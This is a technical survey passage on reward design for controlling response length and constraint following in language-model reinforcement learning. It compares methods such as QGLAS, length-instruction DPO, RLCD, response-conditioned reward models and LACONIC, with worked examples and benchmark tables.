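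In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) applied GR3 to stored rollouts and found that 11.7% of advantages changed sign when the quality scores were graded, but only 0.3% did when the same scores were converted to pass or fail.

Their alternative, quality-gated length advantage shaping (QGLAS), computes each advantage $A_i$ from quality alone and then adds a bonus:

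$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda_g h_i.$$

Only responses that already have a positive advantage can receive it. If $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean length of those responses, then for each of them

$$h_i = \frac{1}{0.5}\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{L_{\text{ref}} - \ell_i}{L_{\text{ref}}},\,0,\,0.5\right),$$

and $h_i$ is zero for every other response. The bonus therefore grows until a response is half the reference length. Longer responses lose nothing.

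The group's bonus strength $\lambda_g$ depends on how much the good responses differ in quality:

$$\lambda_g = \frac{s_{\text{all}}}{\sigma_r}\left[0.3 + 0.3\left(1 - \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{s_+}{s_{\text{all}}},0,1\right)\right)\right].$$

Here $s_{\text{all}}$ is the gap between the best reward and the 25th percentile, $s_+$ is the range of rewards among responses with positive advantages, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of all the rewards. If the good responses are almost equally good, brevity counts for more. (The formula drops $\sigma_r$ if the training algorithm doesn't divide advantages by it, as in the paper's own experiments.)

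The next table applies all three methods to the photosynthesis answers, which are treated as having no reasoning text. For GRLC, the quality scores are converted to a 1-to-5 scale.

| Answer | Quality only | GR3 | GRLC | QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 180 words | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Empty, 17 words | −1.40 | −1.34 | −1.41 | −1.40 |
| Good, 30 words | 0.56 | 1.07 | 0.73 | 1.24 |

Each method gives the 30-word answer the largest advantage without reinforcing the empty one.

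Weng and colleagues then trained two models with each method, choosing settings that shortened responses by about the same amount. The scores are averages over IFBench, difficult chat prompts and creative writing, and the token counts include reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| Quality reward only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
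| GR3 | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| GRLC | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

GR3 looks much worse here than in the experiments of Li and colleagues, where it didn't reduce quality. However, its effect on length differed between the two tests. In the earlier test, ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, while training with GR3 kept it almost unchanged. In the newer test, training on quality alone lengthened Qwen3-4B's responses by only 11%, while training with GR3 made them a quarter shorter than the untrained model's. A gentler setting of GR3, which shortened responses by 17% relative to quality-only training, kept 94% of the quality gain.

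Still, QGLAS shortened answers just as much with almost no loss of quality, and its lead held in all three repetitions with Qwen3-4B. GR3's reversed advantages seem to explain part of the difference, since GR3 kept 87% of the quality gain instead of 76% when Weng and colleagues set them to zero.

### A simpler penalty in Rufus-Air

Chang and colleagues used a plainer rule in the last stage of training Rufus-Air. They had noticed that its answers, leaving out the reasoning, grew during earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful. The rule lowers the reward of an over-length response linearly, but only if the reward model gave it a positive score. They describe it in words, which fit a formula such as

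$$R' = \begin{cases} R - k\,\max(0,\,L - L_0) & \text{if } R > 0,\\ R & \text{if } R \le 0, \end{cases}$$

where $L_0$ is the length at which the penalty begins and $k$ its strength. Other methods adjust such a weight during training with a Lagrange multiplier.

A weakness of this rule is that zero is an arbitrary point on a reward model's scale, since the Bradley-Terry model fixes only differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but make the penalty apply to more responses. The training prompts came from HH-RLHF, where even the preferred responses average −4.2, so the penalty would not apply to a typical one at any length. Rufus-Air's own answers may well score higher.

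The stage raised the model's win rate on difficult chat prompts from 83.1% to 89.1% and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. These figures compare the model before and after the whole stage, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

### Answers that become too short

Reinforcement learning can also shorten answers too much. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, trained models that answer questions about images. During training, the accuracy reward rose, but responses steadily got shorter and often became incomplete. Rules could check about three quarters of the training questions, and a learned reward scored the rest, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of reward caused the shortening.

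They added a penalty for incorrect responses that are shorter than the shortest correct response in the group:

$$P_i = -\operatorname{clip}\big(\ell_{\min}^{\text{correct}} - \ell_i,\; 0,\; P_{\max}\big).$$

If the shortest correct response has 40 tokens, a wrong one with 25 tokens loses 15 points, or $P_{\max}$ if that is smaller. Correct responses lose nothing, so the policy can still be brief when it is right. In the reported runs, this penalty stabilized response length.

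A length penalty can itself cause the collapse, even when a reward model measures quality. Weng and colleagues removed the safeguards from QGLAS, so that any short response could earn a bonus and long ones could lose reward. Responses became 58% shorter than with quality-only training, and only about a third of the quality gain remained.

### Average length and stated limits

All these methods control the average length of answers, but none of their formulas includes the length the user asked for. If the user had asked for at least 150 words on photosynthesis, and this had not affected the reward model's scores, every advantage in the table of three answers would be unchanged, and training would still favour the 30-word answer most.

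Shorter answers will exceed fewer length limits by default, but the policy doesn't learn to adjust its length when the limit changes. QGLAS is particularly unsuited to a strict maximum because it never turns a positive advantage negative. The good 180-word answer keeps its advantage of 0.84, so training reinforces it even if the limit was 100 words. Teaching the policy to follow the limit requires either a reward term that compares the length with the stated number or a reward model trained on preferences that depend on the instruction.

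Training on a general reward model can weaken constraint following. In experiments by Weng and colleagues, training on the quality reward alone lowered the IFBench score from 29.2 to 26.9 for Qwen3-4B and from 53.0 to 40.1 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Adding QGLAS lowered both scores by about one more point. When a judge model supplied the quality reward instead, Qwen3-4B's score rose to about 33, with or without QGLAS. These overall scores are only indirect evidence about word limits.

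Developers of larger models train constraints separately from human preferences. NVIDIA used 46,000 prompts with checkable constraints in its RLVR stages and controlled verbosity in a separate RLHF stage. Chang and colleagues left instruction-following prompts out of Rufus-Air's RLHF stage because the reward model could not reliably assess complex constraints. An earlier stage, in which a judge model checked whether responses followed the instructions, had raised the IFBench score from 63.8 to 77.8. The RLHF stage, which included a length penalty, changed the score by less than a point.

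## Building preference pairs that differ in compliance

Suppose annotators compare two explanations of photosynthesis and prefer one of 150 words to one of 80. If "in at most 100 words" is added to the prompt, the 150-word answer breaks the limit and the label reverses, although neither answer has changed. A model trained on both comparisons has to take the limit into account, because always favouring the same answer would get one of them wrong.

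Preference pairs that differ in compliance provide a simple *contrastive proxy reward*, a proxy reward that comes from comparing responses. Developers set up the comparison when they build the preference data, by pairing a response that keeps the constraint with one that breaks it. Other contrastive rewards compare each rollout with a baseline response during training.

### Adding limits to existing preferences

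*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* introduces length-instruction fine-tuning, which uses ordinary preference data to build pairs that differ in compliance. The researchers started with 3,200 pairs of human-ranked responses from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. They dropped 223 pairs whose responses differed in length by less than 10 words and made two new examples from each remaining pair. Each new example begins with an instruction to answer in N words or less, followed by the request.

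In the first example, N is 10 words more than the length of the longer response, so both responses fit the limit and the annotators' preference stands. In the second, N is a random number between the two lengths, so the shorter response wins regardless of which one the annotators preferred. The table shows which response wins for the pair above.

| Limit in the prompt | If annotators preferred 150 words | If annotators preferred 80 words |
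|---|---|---|
| None | 150 words | 80 words |
| 160 words | 150 words | 80 words |
| 100 words | 80 words | 80 words |

The label reverses only if annotators preferred the longer response, as they did in 1,894 pairs. By these rules, about a third of the 5,954 new examples should have reversed labels. The paper reports 1,083 reversals, but that is its count of pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter response, and those labels do not reverse.

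The loose limits prevent the model from learning to favour the shorter response whenever a prompt mentions a limit. If every limit were tight, the shorter response would always be the preferred one. With the loose limits included, it is preferred in only 68% of the new examples.

The researchers then trained the model with DPO on the original and new pairs together, so it also saw prompts without a limit. Each table cell gives the percentage of AlpacaEval-LI answers that broke the limit, followed by the win rate.

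| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO with added limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B base | 62.6 / 0.6 | 65.8 / 4.6 | 7.1 / 13.6 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 28.2 / 11.3 | 15.1 / 10.4 | 2.7 / 14.2 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 71.6 / 0.2 | 58.1 / 5.0 | 6.1 / 11.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.0 / 22.5 | 7.1 / 25.1 | 3.1 / 25.6 |

For the base models, the win rate more than doubled compared with ordinary DPO, but almost all of the gain came from compliance, because an answer over the limit loses automatically. Among answers within the limit, the Llama-2 base model's win rate was about 13.5% with ordinary DPO and 14.6% with added limits, while the Llama-3 base model's stayed at about 12%. The comparison is rough, but training with added limits doesn't seem to have made the answers worse.

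The researchers also tried a version of DPO that penalizes length in general. With the stronger of two penalties, the Llama-2 base model wrote shorter answers but still broke 45.0% of the limits. As the researchers tightened the limits in steps to a tenth of their original size, ordinary DPO's violation rate rose to almost 100% and the length penalty showed a similar trend, while the model trained with added limits stayed below 10%. Nearly all the tightest limits were under 50 words, and few limits in the training data were that short, so the model had learned to adjust its answers to the stated limit and not just to write less.

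This test measured only violations, not how helpful the answers were. When a user asked for help with their handwriting and set a limit of 20 words, the trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct replied, "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!" With a 40-word limit, it gave actual advice.

On prompts without a limit, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was higher than with ordinary DPO for the Llama-2 base model (9.9% vs. 8.6%) but lower for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (22.7% vs. 25.8%), whose answers also became slightly shorter. The experiment covered only maximum limits, all stated in the same wording.

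### Labels from two prompts

A program can't check some constraints, such as a friendly tone. One way to get labels for these is to ask a model for one response that has the quality and one that lacks it, and to assume that the model followed both instructions.

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) used this idea to make models more helpful and less harmful, in a method called *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation). They wrote a positive and a negative version of each prompt, which might differ only in a note asking for a harmless or a harmful reply. A language model answered both, and they automatically labeled the reply to the positive prompt as preferred. They trained a reward model on these pairs and then used PPO to train the policy. Singhal and colleagues later used the dialogue data from RLCD to study length bias.

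The two prompts should be as similar as possible in every other respect. Otherwise, the replies will differ in ways unrelated to the intended quality, and the reward model may learn those differences instead. Yang and colleagues suggest that this similarity often matters more than a strong contrast.

The usual alternative was to sample two replies to the same prompt and have a language model choose the better one. Yang and colleagues argue that such replies are often too similar for a weak judge to rank reliably. In one of their examples, both replies help a user insult someone, and the judge gives one a 58% chance of being better.

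Human raters compared the resulting models on a scale where the two average scores add up to 9. RLCD's lead over the judge-based method shrank when a larger model produced the training data. With a 7-billion-parameter model, RLCD scored 5.88 against 3.12 for helpfulness and 5.62 against 3.38 for harmlessness. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 4.51 against 4.49 and 4.71 against 4.29. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were early ones without instruction tuning, but they suggest that labels from prompts help most when the available judge is weak.

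Neither prompt concerned length, but the preferred replies still tended to be longer. Even after Singhal and colleagues balanced the pairs by length, reward models trained on this data kept a length bias.

### A classifier trained on constructed labels

In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to prompts with several constraints. They had GPT-4o add up to five constraints to each of 3,000 instructions, then made versions of each instruction with only the first constraint, the first two, and so on. If the third constraint is a friendly tone, the response $o_3$, written for the first three constraints, becomes a positive example of friendliness, and $o_2$, written for the first two, becomes a negative one.

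These examples train a classifier $f(o,c)$ to estimate the probability that response $o$ meets constraint $c$, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k}\big[\log f(o_k,c_k) + \log\big(1-f(o_{k-1},c_k)\big)\big].$$

During GRPO training, code checks the hard constraints and the classifier scores the soft ones. The reward is the average score over all the constraints in the prompt. The classifier is given the constraint and the response but not the request, so if the prompt asks for a friendly explanation of photosynthesis, a friendly answer about the wrong subject could score as highly as one about photosynthesis.

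To test the labels, three students ranked five responses to each of 50 instructions by how well each met the constraints. Their rankings closely matched the order implied by the number of constraints each response was written for. Kendall's tau, which is 100 for identical rankings, was 94.0, so about 97% of pairs were in the same order.

That figure includes easy comparisons, such as a response written for one constraint against one written for five, but the training labels depend on neighbouring responses. If all the disagreements were between neighbours, about 7.5% of neighbouring pairs would be in the wrong order. A ranking also doesn't show whether the better response meets the constraint or the worse one breaks it.

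Ren and colleagues then compared several sources of reward by training the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with each. The table includes QwQ-32B, the large judge that Peng and colleagues used, and the smaller judge they trained on its verdicts. Agreement is Kendall's tau with human rankings for prompts with five constraints, and the times come from the same test.

| Source of reward | Agreement | Time | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
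|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
| QwQ-32B, each constraint separately | 74.8 | 37.1 s | 72.5 | 46.0 | 51.1 |
| QwQ-32B, all constraints at once | 73.2 | 35.7 s | 69.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| Smaller judge, 7B | 61.2 | 7.4 s | 69.1 | 41.0 | 41.6 |
| Classifier, 7B | 61.2 | 0.3 s | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |

The classifier's main advantage over QwQ-32B was speed. It was over 100 times faster and gave nearly the same IFEval score. It did better on two of the three benchmarks when QwQ-32B gave an all-or-nothing verdict, but QwQ-32B led on all three when it scored each constraint separately, as the classifier does.

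### How often constructed labels are wrong

RLCD and the classifier both assume that a response meets a constraint if the prompt asked for it and breaks it otherwise. Suppose a model writes in a friendly tone 80% of the time when asked and 30% of the time when not asked. If the two responses in each pair are independent, the pairs divide as follows.

| Response to the prompt with the constraint | Response to the prompt without it | Share of pairs | Label |
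|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Not friendly | 56% | Correct |
| Not friendly | Friendly | 6% | Reversed |
| Friendly | Friendly | 24% | Uninformative |
| Not friendly | Not friendly | 14% | Uninformative |

So 56% of pairs have the right order, 6% have the wrong order, and 38% contain no information about friendliness. The events probably aren't fully independent, because responses on some subjects tend to be friendlier than on others. In the extreme case, the prompted response is friendly whenever the other response is friendly by chance. Half the pairs then have the right order, none have the wrong order, and half contain no information.

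In both cases, correct pairs exceed reversed ones by 50 percentage points. If the compliance rate is $p$ with the constraint in the prompt and $q$ without it, the difference is always $p-q$. Constructed labels therefore work best when adding the constraint to the prompt raises compliance a lot. They work poorly if the model usually complies without being asked, or rarely complies even when asked. For example, Llama 3.1 hit the exact length of a news summary only 7.7% of the time, so at most about 8% of pairs could have had a correct label.

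Random errors weaken the reward but don't necessarily reverse it. Given the figures in the table, about 90% of the pairs that differ in friendliness are in the right order, so a reward model can still learn to score friendly responses higher.

The classifier's training data is noisier because each response needs its own pass or fail label. In the example, 20% of the positive labels and 30% of the negative ones are wrong. A well-fitted classifier that could detect only friendliness would give friendly responses a score of $0.8/(0.8+0.3)\approx 0.73$ and other responses $0.2/(0.2+0.7)\approx 0.22$. With a single constraint, the narrow gap between these scores makes little difference, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. But if the reward averages this score with a 0 or 1 from code that checks a word limit, tone changes the reward only about half as much as the word limit does.

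Ren and colleagues' labels seem cleaner than those in this example. In their test, a classifier trained on human labels was 86.1% accurate, compared with 85.3% for one trained on constructed labels.

Systematic differences do more harm than random errors. If the model opens most of its friendly responses with "Hi there!", a reward model may learn to reward the greeting, even when both responses in a pair are equally friendly. Adding more pairs of the same kind won't correct this.

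### When to check the response directly

If a program can check the constraint, there is little reason to trust a constructed label. If the figures in the table described a word limit instead of a tone, a word counter would remove the 38% of pairs that are uninformative and correct the 6% that are reversed. The remaining 62% would all be in the right order.

Ren and colleagues' results support checking constraints with code where possible. When they let the classifier score the hard constraints too, performance fell by 4.2 points on IFEval and by 6.9 on Collie, a benchmark that includes counting tasks. But one of their examples of a soft constraint is a maximum of 25 words, so the classifier seems to have judged some limits that code could have checked.

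Wang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to Constraints for Data-Efficient Language Model Customization*, sampled several responses to the same prompt, scored each directly with an automatic verifier and trained the model to prefer those with higher scores. They looked for responses with clearly different scores, because even people find it hard to rank two that comply about equally well. Both responses in a pair should also be fairly likely to come from the model, since penalizing a response it would almost never give teaches it little.

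One of their tests used one-sentence news summaries. The verifier measured how well the summary's meaning matched the article, so the method needed no human-written summaries. People's average rating for consistency rose from 0.54 to 0.68, the same as after fine-tuning on human-written summaries. Informativeness rose from 2.78 to 3.12, slightly below the 3.24 after fine-tuning.

Contrasting prompts can still be useful for generating responses that a program then labels. If responses comply 80% of the time when the prompt includes the constraint and 30% of the time when it doesn't, a pair with one response from each prompt will differ in compliance 62% of the time. The figure is 32% when both responses come from the prompt with the constraint and 42% when both come from the prompt without it.

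For a constraint such as tone, a developer chooses between constructed labels and a judge model. The developer can have people check about a hundred responses to each prompt to estimate $p$ and $q$, then test the judge on the same responses. The judge is the better choice if it is more accurate and fast enough.

### Whether the reward model reads the prompt

Even with correct labels, a reward model may not learn to use the prompt when it scores a response. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests this with *contrast instructions*, which are pairs of similar prompts that need different answers. For example, the correct answer is cyan, magenta and yellow for a prompt about the primary colours in subtractive colour models, but red, green and blue for one about additive models.

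The test has two parts. Response consistency measures how often the reward model scores the right answer higher than the other prompt's answer. Instruction consistency measures how often an answer scores higher with its own prompt than with the other one. Reward models based on LLaMA-7B scored 53.6% and 49.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People scored 82.8% and 81.7%.

The low instruction consistency matters less than the low response consistency. Standard reward-model training and GRPO compare only responses to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts needn't be comparable. But low response consistency means the reward model can barely distinguish an answer that fits the prompt from one that doesn't.

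Shen and colleagues also found that more consistent reward models led to more useful responses after RLHF. But their two remedies, which don't change the form of the preference pairs, raised response consistency only to 57.3%.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this weakness. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, trained six reward models on OpenAssistant and then replaced the prompts in the test data. One model picked the preferred response 63.9% of the time with the correct prompt, 64.1% when the prompt was replaced with the words "empty prompt", and 64.4% with a random prompt from another pair. All six made the same choice more than 85% of the time regardless of the prompt. When two responses had the same meaning but only one met a stated length limit, the models did no better than chance at picking the one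 that met it.

A version of contrast instructions for length limits could use the two answers from the start of this section. The 80-word answer should score higher with "at most 100 words", and the 150-word answer should score higher with "at most 200 words". A reward model that always prefers the shorter answer would pass the first comparison and fail the second.

### Comparing prompts instead of responses

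Reversing labels has a drawback: the better response must sometimes be labeled as rejected. Cai and colleagues trained reward models on length-instruction data extended to include minimums. The models quickly learned to recognize which responses met a length limit, but their ability to recognize quality improved at first and then declined.

Their alternative, *response-conditioned Bradley-Terry modelling*, keeps the response fixed and compares two prompts. Let $x$ be the original prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The method adds a limit that $y_w$ breaks to make the prompt $x^1$, and a limit that $y_l$ keeps to make $x^2$. The reward model $r$ then minimizes

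$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x^1,y_w)\big)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(r(x^2,y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the dataset, where $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

In the photosynthesis example, adding a 100-word maximum to the prompt should lower the 150-word answer's score and raise the 80-word answer's score. Each comparison uses the same response under both prompts, so the response's length and quality alone can't explain the label. The model also trains on the original pairs, where the better answer is still preferred. A program can add all the limits, so the method needs no external language model to create the new prompts.

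Both kinds of comparison are necessary, because a reward model trained only with limits that the response broke gave lower scores whenever the prompt contained a limit, even if the response met it.

Even with both, the reward model could learn a shortcut. Broken limits always go with preferred responses and kept limits with rejected ones, so the model could satisfy every new comparison by narrowing the gap between its scores for good and bad responses whenever a limit appears, without using the number in the limit. Adding both broken and kept limits to every response would remove this shortcut. The test with two responses of the same meaning can detect it, because there is no quality gap to narrow. Cai and colleagues report that their method improves adherence to length limits.

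The quality test used rewritten responses so that the preferred one was shorter in half the pairs and longer in the other half. Standard reward models picked the preferred response 54% to 61% of the time, and those trained with the new method did so 70% to 73% of the time.

Cai and colleagues also derived a version for DPO. For prompts without a length limit, the table gives the percentage of answers that a judge preferred to those of the model before DPO, followed by the average length.

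| Model | Ordinary DPO | Extended length-instruction data | Response-conditioned DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 33.5 (517) | 31.7 (184) | 45.4 (208) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.4 (261) | 25.7 (196) | 44.6 (228) |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 46.3 (436) | 40.2 (158) | 58.1 (202) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.5 (248) | 47.9 (154) | 64.3 (205) |

Training on the extended length-instruction data did worse than ordinary DPO for three of the four models. It did worse more consistently than in the original length-instruction experiments, but Cai and colleagues used different models and added minimum lengths. Their method had the highest win rate for every model, and its answers were slightly longer than those from the length-instruction data.

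They also used the new reward models to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO. With the larger of two reward models, the win rate was 49.3%, compared with 40.3% for a standard reward model, and the answers were on average less than half as long. But no PPO run reached 50%, so unless the judge declared many ties, reinforcement learning did not make the answers better than the original model's.

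## Setting the weight of the limit against quality

A developer who scores length and quality separately has to combine the two scores into one reward. The simplest way is to add them, with a fixed weight on the length score. A gate is stricter, because it counts quality only if the answer stays within the limit. The training program can also adjust the weight during training, raising it while answers are too long and lowering it once they are short enough. A KL penalty can help preserve quality without scoring it, by keeping the policy close to a model that already wrote well.

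### Fixed sums and gates

Let $q$ be a quality score between 0 and 1, and let $c$ be 1 if an answer meets the limit and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted sum is $q + wc$ and the gate is $qc$. The table gives the GRPO advantages of the three photosynthesis answers under a 100-word maximum, using the same invented quality scores as before (0.9, 0.1 and 0.8).

| Answer | Sum, $w=0.5$ | Sum, $w=1$ | Gate |
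|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 180 words | −0.12 | −0.95 | −0.84 |
| Empty, 17 words | −1.16 | −0.43 | −0.56 |
| Good, 30 words | 1.28 | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The 30-word answer scores highest under all three rewards, but they rank the other two answers differently. The empty answer scores higher than the long one once $w$ exceeds 0.8, the difference in quality between them. That order seems wrong for a casual request, but it is arguably right if a form rejects anything over 100 words, since the empty answer can at least be submitted, even though neither is useful.

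The gate ranks every answer within the limit above every answer that exceeds it, without requiring a chosen weight. But like GR3, it fails if quality scores can be negative.

When no rollout fits the limit, the gate gives every rollout a reward of zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. The sum still ranks them by quality, which moves the policy further from the limit if the reward model scores longer answers higher.

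A gate can also be reversed so that length counts only if the answer is correct, as in L1-Max. In *LEAD*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method, DRPO, which penalizes length only in correct answers. It cut the average output of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from 9,213 tokens to 2,647, while accuracy on mathematics fell from 51.9% to 50.7%. GRPO with an equally weighted sum cut the output to 1,847 tokens, but accuracy fell to 48.1%. Because GRPO's outputs were also shorter than DRPO's, part of the accuracy gap may be due to the shorter reasoning.

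### What GRPO does to a fixed weight

A fixed weight may not have the effect the developer intended. As with L1's constant $\alpha$, it matters only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, because GRPO rescales the rewards after adding them. If every rollout is correct, so that they differ only in a length reward $l_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{(1 + w\,l_i) - (1 + w\,\bar l)}{w\,\sigma_l} = \frac{l_i - \bar l}{\sigma_l},$$

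where $\bar l$ and $\sigma_l$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. The weight cancels. With a linear length penalty, correct answers of 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 tokens get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the penalty is a whole point per token or a millionth of one. The same thing happens when every rollout is wrong, and training then favours the shortest wrong answer. Even in mixed groups, Wei and colleagues point out, the reward with the larger spread dominates.

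To fix this, they normalize each reward within the group before applying the weights, as in an earlier method called GDPO. With a weight of 0.1 on length, the four correct answers would get advantages of 0.13, 0.04, −0.04 and −0.13 before a final rescaling across the whole batch.

LEAD builds on this by adjusting the weights during training, giving more weight to a reward that still varies a lot and is far from its maximum. The weight on length started near 0.5 and fell to about 0.07. LEAD also replaces the shared length budget with a separate target for each problem, set to the average length of the policy's own correct answers. Wei and colleagues argue that a single budget cuts necessary steps from answers to hard problems and leaves padding in answers to easy ones.

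With LEAD, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used 3,714 tokens on average and reached 53.4% accuracy, slightly above its score before training. A 7-billion-parameter model used a third fewer tokens than before, but its accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.2%.

It's hard to tell how much of this comes from separate normalization. GDPO, which normalizes separately but keeps the weights fixed, scored 45.5% on the smaller model, below the ordinary sum. And when Wei and colleagues gave length no weight, their training setup still beat ordinary GRPO by 50.6% to 44.6%, a gap they attribute to other differences such as optimizer settings and the final rescaling. The cancellation is simple arithmetic and certainly happens, but how much it hurts results in practice is much less clear.

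### A multiplier that follows the budget

Instead of guessing a weight, a developer can state the goal as a constraint. If $r$ is the quality reward, $L$ the length of a response and $B$ the budget, the goal is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[L] \le B.$$

The standard method moves the constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{B} - 1\right).$$

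This expression is called the Lagrangian. We can treat the problem as a game in which an opponent picks $\lambda$ to make the expression as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can make the expression arbitrarily low by raising $\lambda$, so the policy never gains by going over. If the policy is under budget, the opponent's best choice is $\lambda = 0$, and only the reward remains. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the original problem.

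Training alternates between the two sides. The policy takes a step that raises $\mathcal{L}$, and then $\lambda$ takes a small step that lowers it. The slope of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(\mathbb{E}[L]/B - 1)$, so with the batch's average length $\bar L$ and a step size $\eta$ the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\bar L}{B} - 1\right)\right).$$

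With a budget of 1,000 tokens and $\eta = 0.01$, a batch that averages 1,500 tokens raises $\lambda$ by 0.005, and one that averages 800 lowers it by 0.002.

To update the policy, each response needs its own reward, and the Lagrangian suggests $r - \lambda(L-B)/B$. This linear penalty can favor short wrong answers over long correct ones. With $B = 1{,}000$, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens scores $1 - 0.5\lambda$, while a wrong answer of 200 tokens scores $0.8\lambda$. The wrong answer scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds $1/1.3 \approx 0.77$.

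Problems can start well before that, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The budget then cancels out when responses are compared, and shorter responses are favored even among those already within the budget. In a group of wrong answers, the shortest gets the highest advantage at any positive $\lambda$.

Liu and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with the linear cost and a budget of 550 tokens. During training, its average response shrank to fewer than 10 tokens and its accuracy dropped from 40% to 8%. Responses that far under budget lower the multiplier again, and the model recovered to 37.2% accuracy by the end of training, the same as with the cost that Liu and colleagues recommend. The collapse therefore needn't ruin the final model, but a developer who stopped training during it would be left with a model that gets most problems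 wrong.

### How LACONIC changes the cost

LACONIC, their method, charges nothing for responses within the budget:

$$c = \max\!\left(\frac{L-B}{B},\; 0\right).$$

The reward is $r - \lambda c$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is still updated from the average length rather than the average of $c$, because $c$ is never negative and updates based on it could never lower $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ reaches zero, training becomes ordinary GRPO.

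Liu and colleagues also cap the multiplier at

$$\Lambda = \frac{B}{L_{\max} - B},$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the longest response that training allows. With a budget of 1,000 and a maximum of 4,000 tokens, the cap is one third. The correct 1,500-token answer then scores at least 0.83 and the wrong 200-token answer scores 0, so LACONIC avoids the reversal. Even a correct answer of the maximum length never scores below zero.

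This protection depends on answers being scored as simply right or wrong. If a reward model gives a good 1,500-token answer 0.6 and a mediocre 200-token answer 0.5, a multiplier of one third reduces the good answer's score to 0.43, below the mediocre answer's.

LACONIC's main experiments used the same kind of mathematics problems as L1, so Liu and colleagues could compare the two. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, followed by the average number of tokens. LACONIC's budget was 2,000 tokens for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 1,000 for Qwen3-8B.

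| Training | DeepScaleR-1.5B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 (5,176) | – |
| GRPO | 48.4 (3,484) | 55.0 (2,042) |
| L1-Exact | 44.6 (3,904) | 50.1 (1,170) |
| L1-Max | 45.4 (2,231) | 51.6 (1,192) |
| LACONIC | 50.3 (2,462) | 52.2 (1,096) |

On the smaller model, LACONIC was almost five points more accurate than L1-Max but used about 10% more tokens. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, it used fewer than L1-Max's 2,119 and was still three points more accurate. On the larger model, its lead over L1-Max was under one point, and it scored almost three points below GRPO.

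The comparison is a little unfair to L1, though, because the table doesn't measure its ability to adjust its reasoning to whatever length the prompt specifies. A LACONIC model has a single budget, which is fixed during training and doesn't appear in the prompt.

To test the adaptive multiplier itself, Liu and colleagues also trained DeepScaleR-1.5B with fixed values of $\lambda$ and a budget of 1,000.

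| Multiplier | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 46.8 | 3,396 |
| 0.01 | 45.6 | 2,897 |
| 0.05 | 41.5 | 1,528 |
| Adaptive | 47.1 | 1,643 |

The adaptive version's answers were about as short as those from the run with the heaviest fixed weight, and its accuracy was more than five points higher. This is the most direct evidence here against a fixed weight, although it covers only three values. The size of the fixed weight also clearly mattered. LACONIC adds its rewards before normalizing them, so Wei and colleagues' cancellation applies to groups in which every answer is correct, but the training problems presumably also produced many groups with both correct and incorrect answers.

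Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, clipping the cost lowers the expected reward by at most $B/L_{\max}$ compared with the best policy that meets the budget. With a budget $B$ of 2,000 and a maximum length $L_{\max}$ of 4,000, the bound allows a loss of 50 percentage points of accuracy. They call the bound conservative, and it is far too loose to support the results in the table.

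### What an average budget permits

LACONIC constrains the average response length, so individual responses can exceed the budget. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B averaged 1,556 tokens on the MATH benchmark but 3,976 on much harder problems from the AIME competition. A model that meets its budget in training may also exceed it on other questions. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the average response was over budget on all four benchmarks.

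An average length suits a computing budget but not a user's word limit. If 99% of answers have 101 words and 1% have one word, the average is exactly 100, but 99% of the answers break a 100-word limit.

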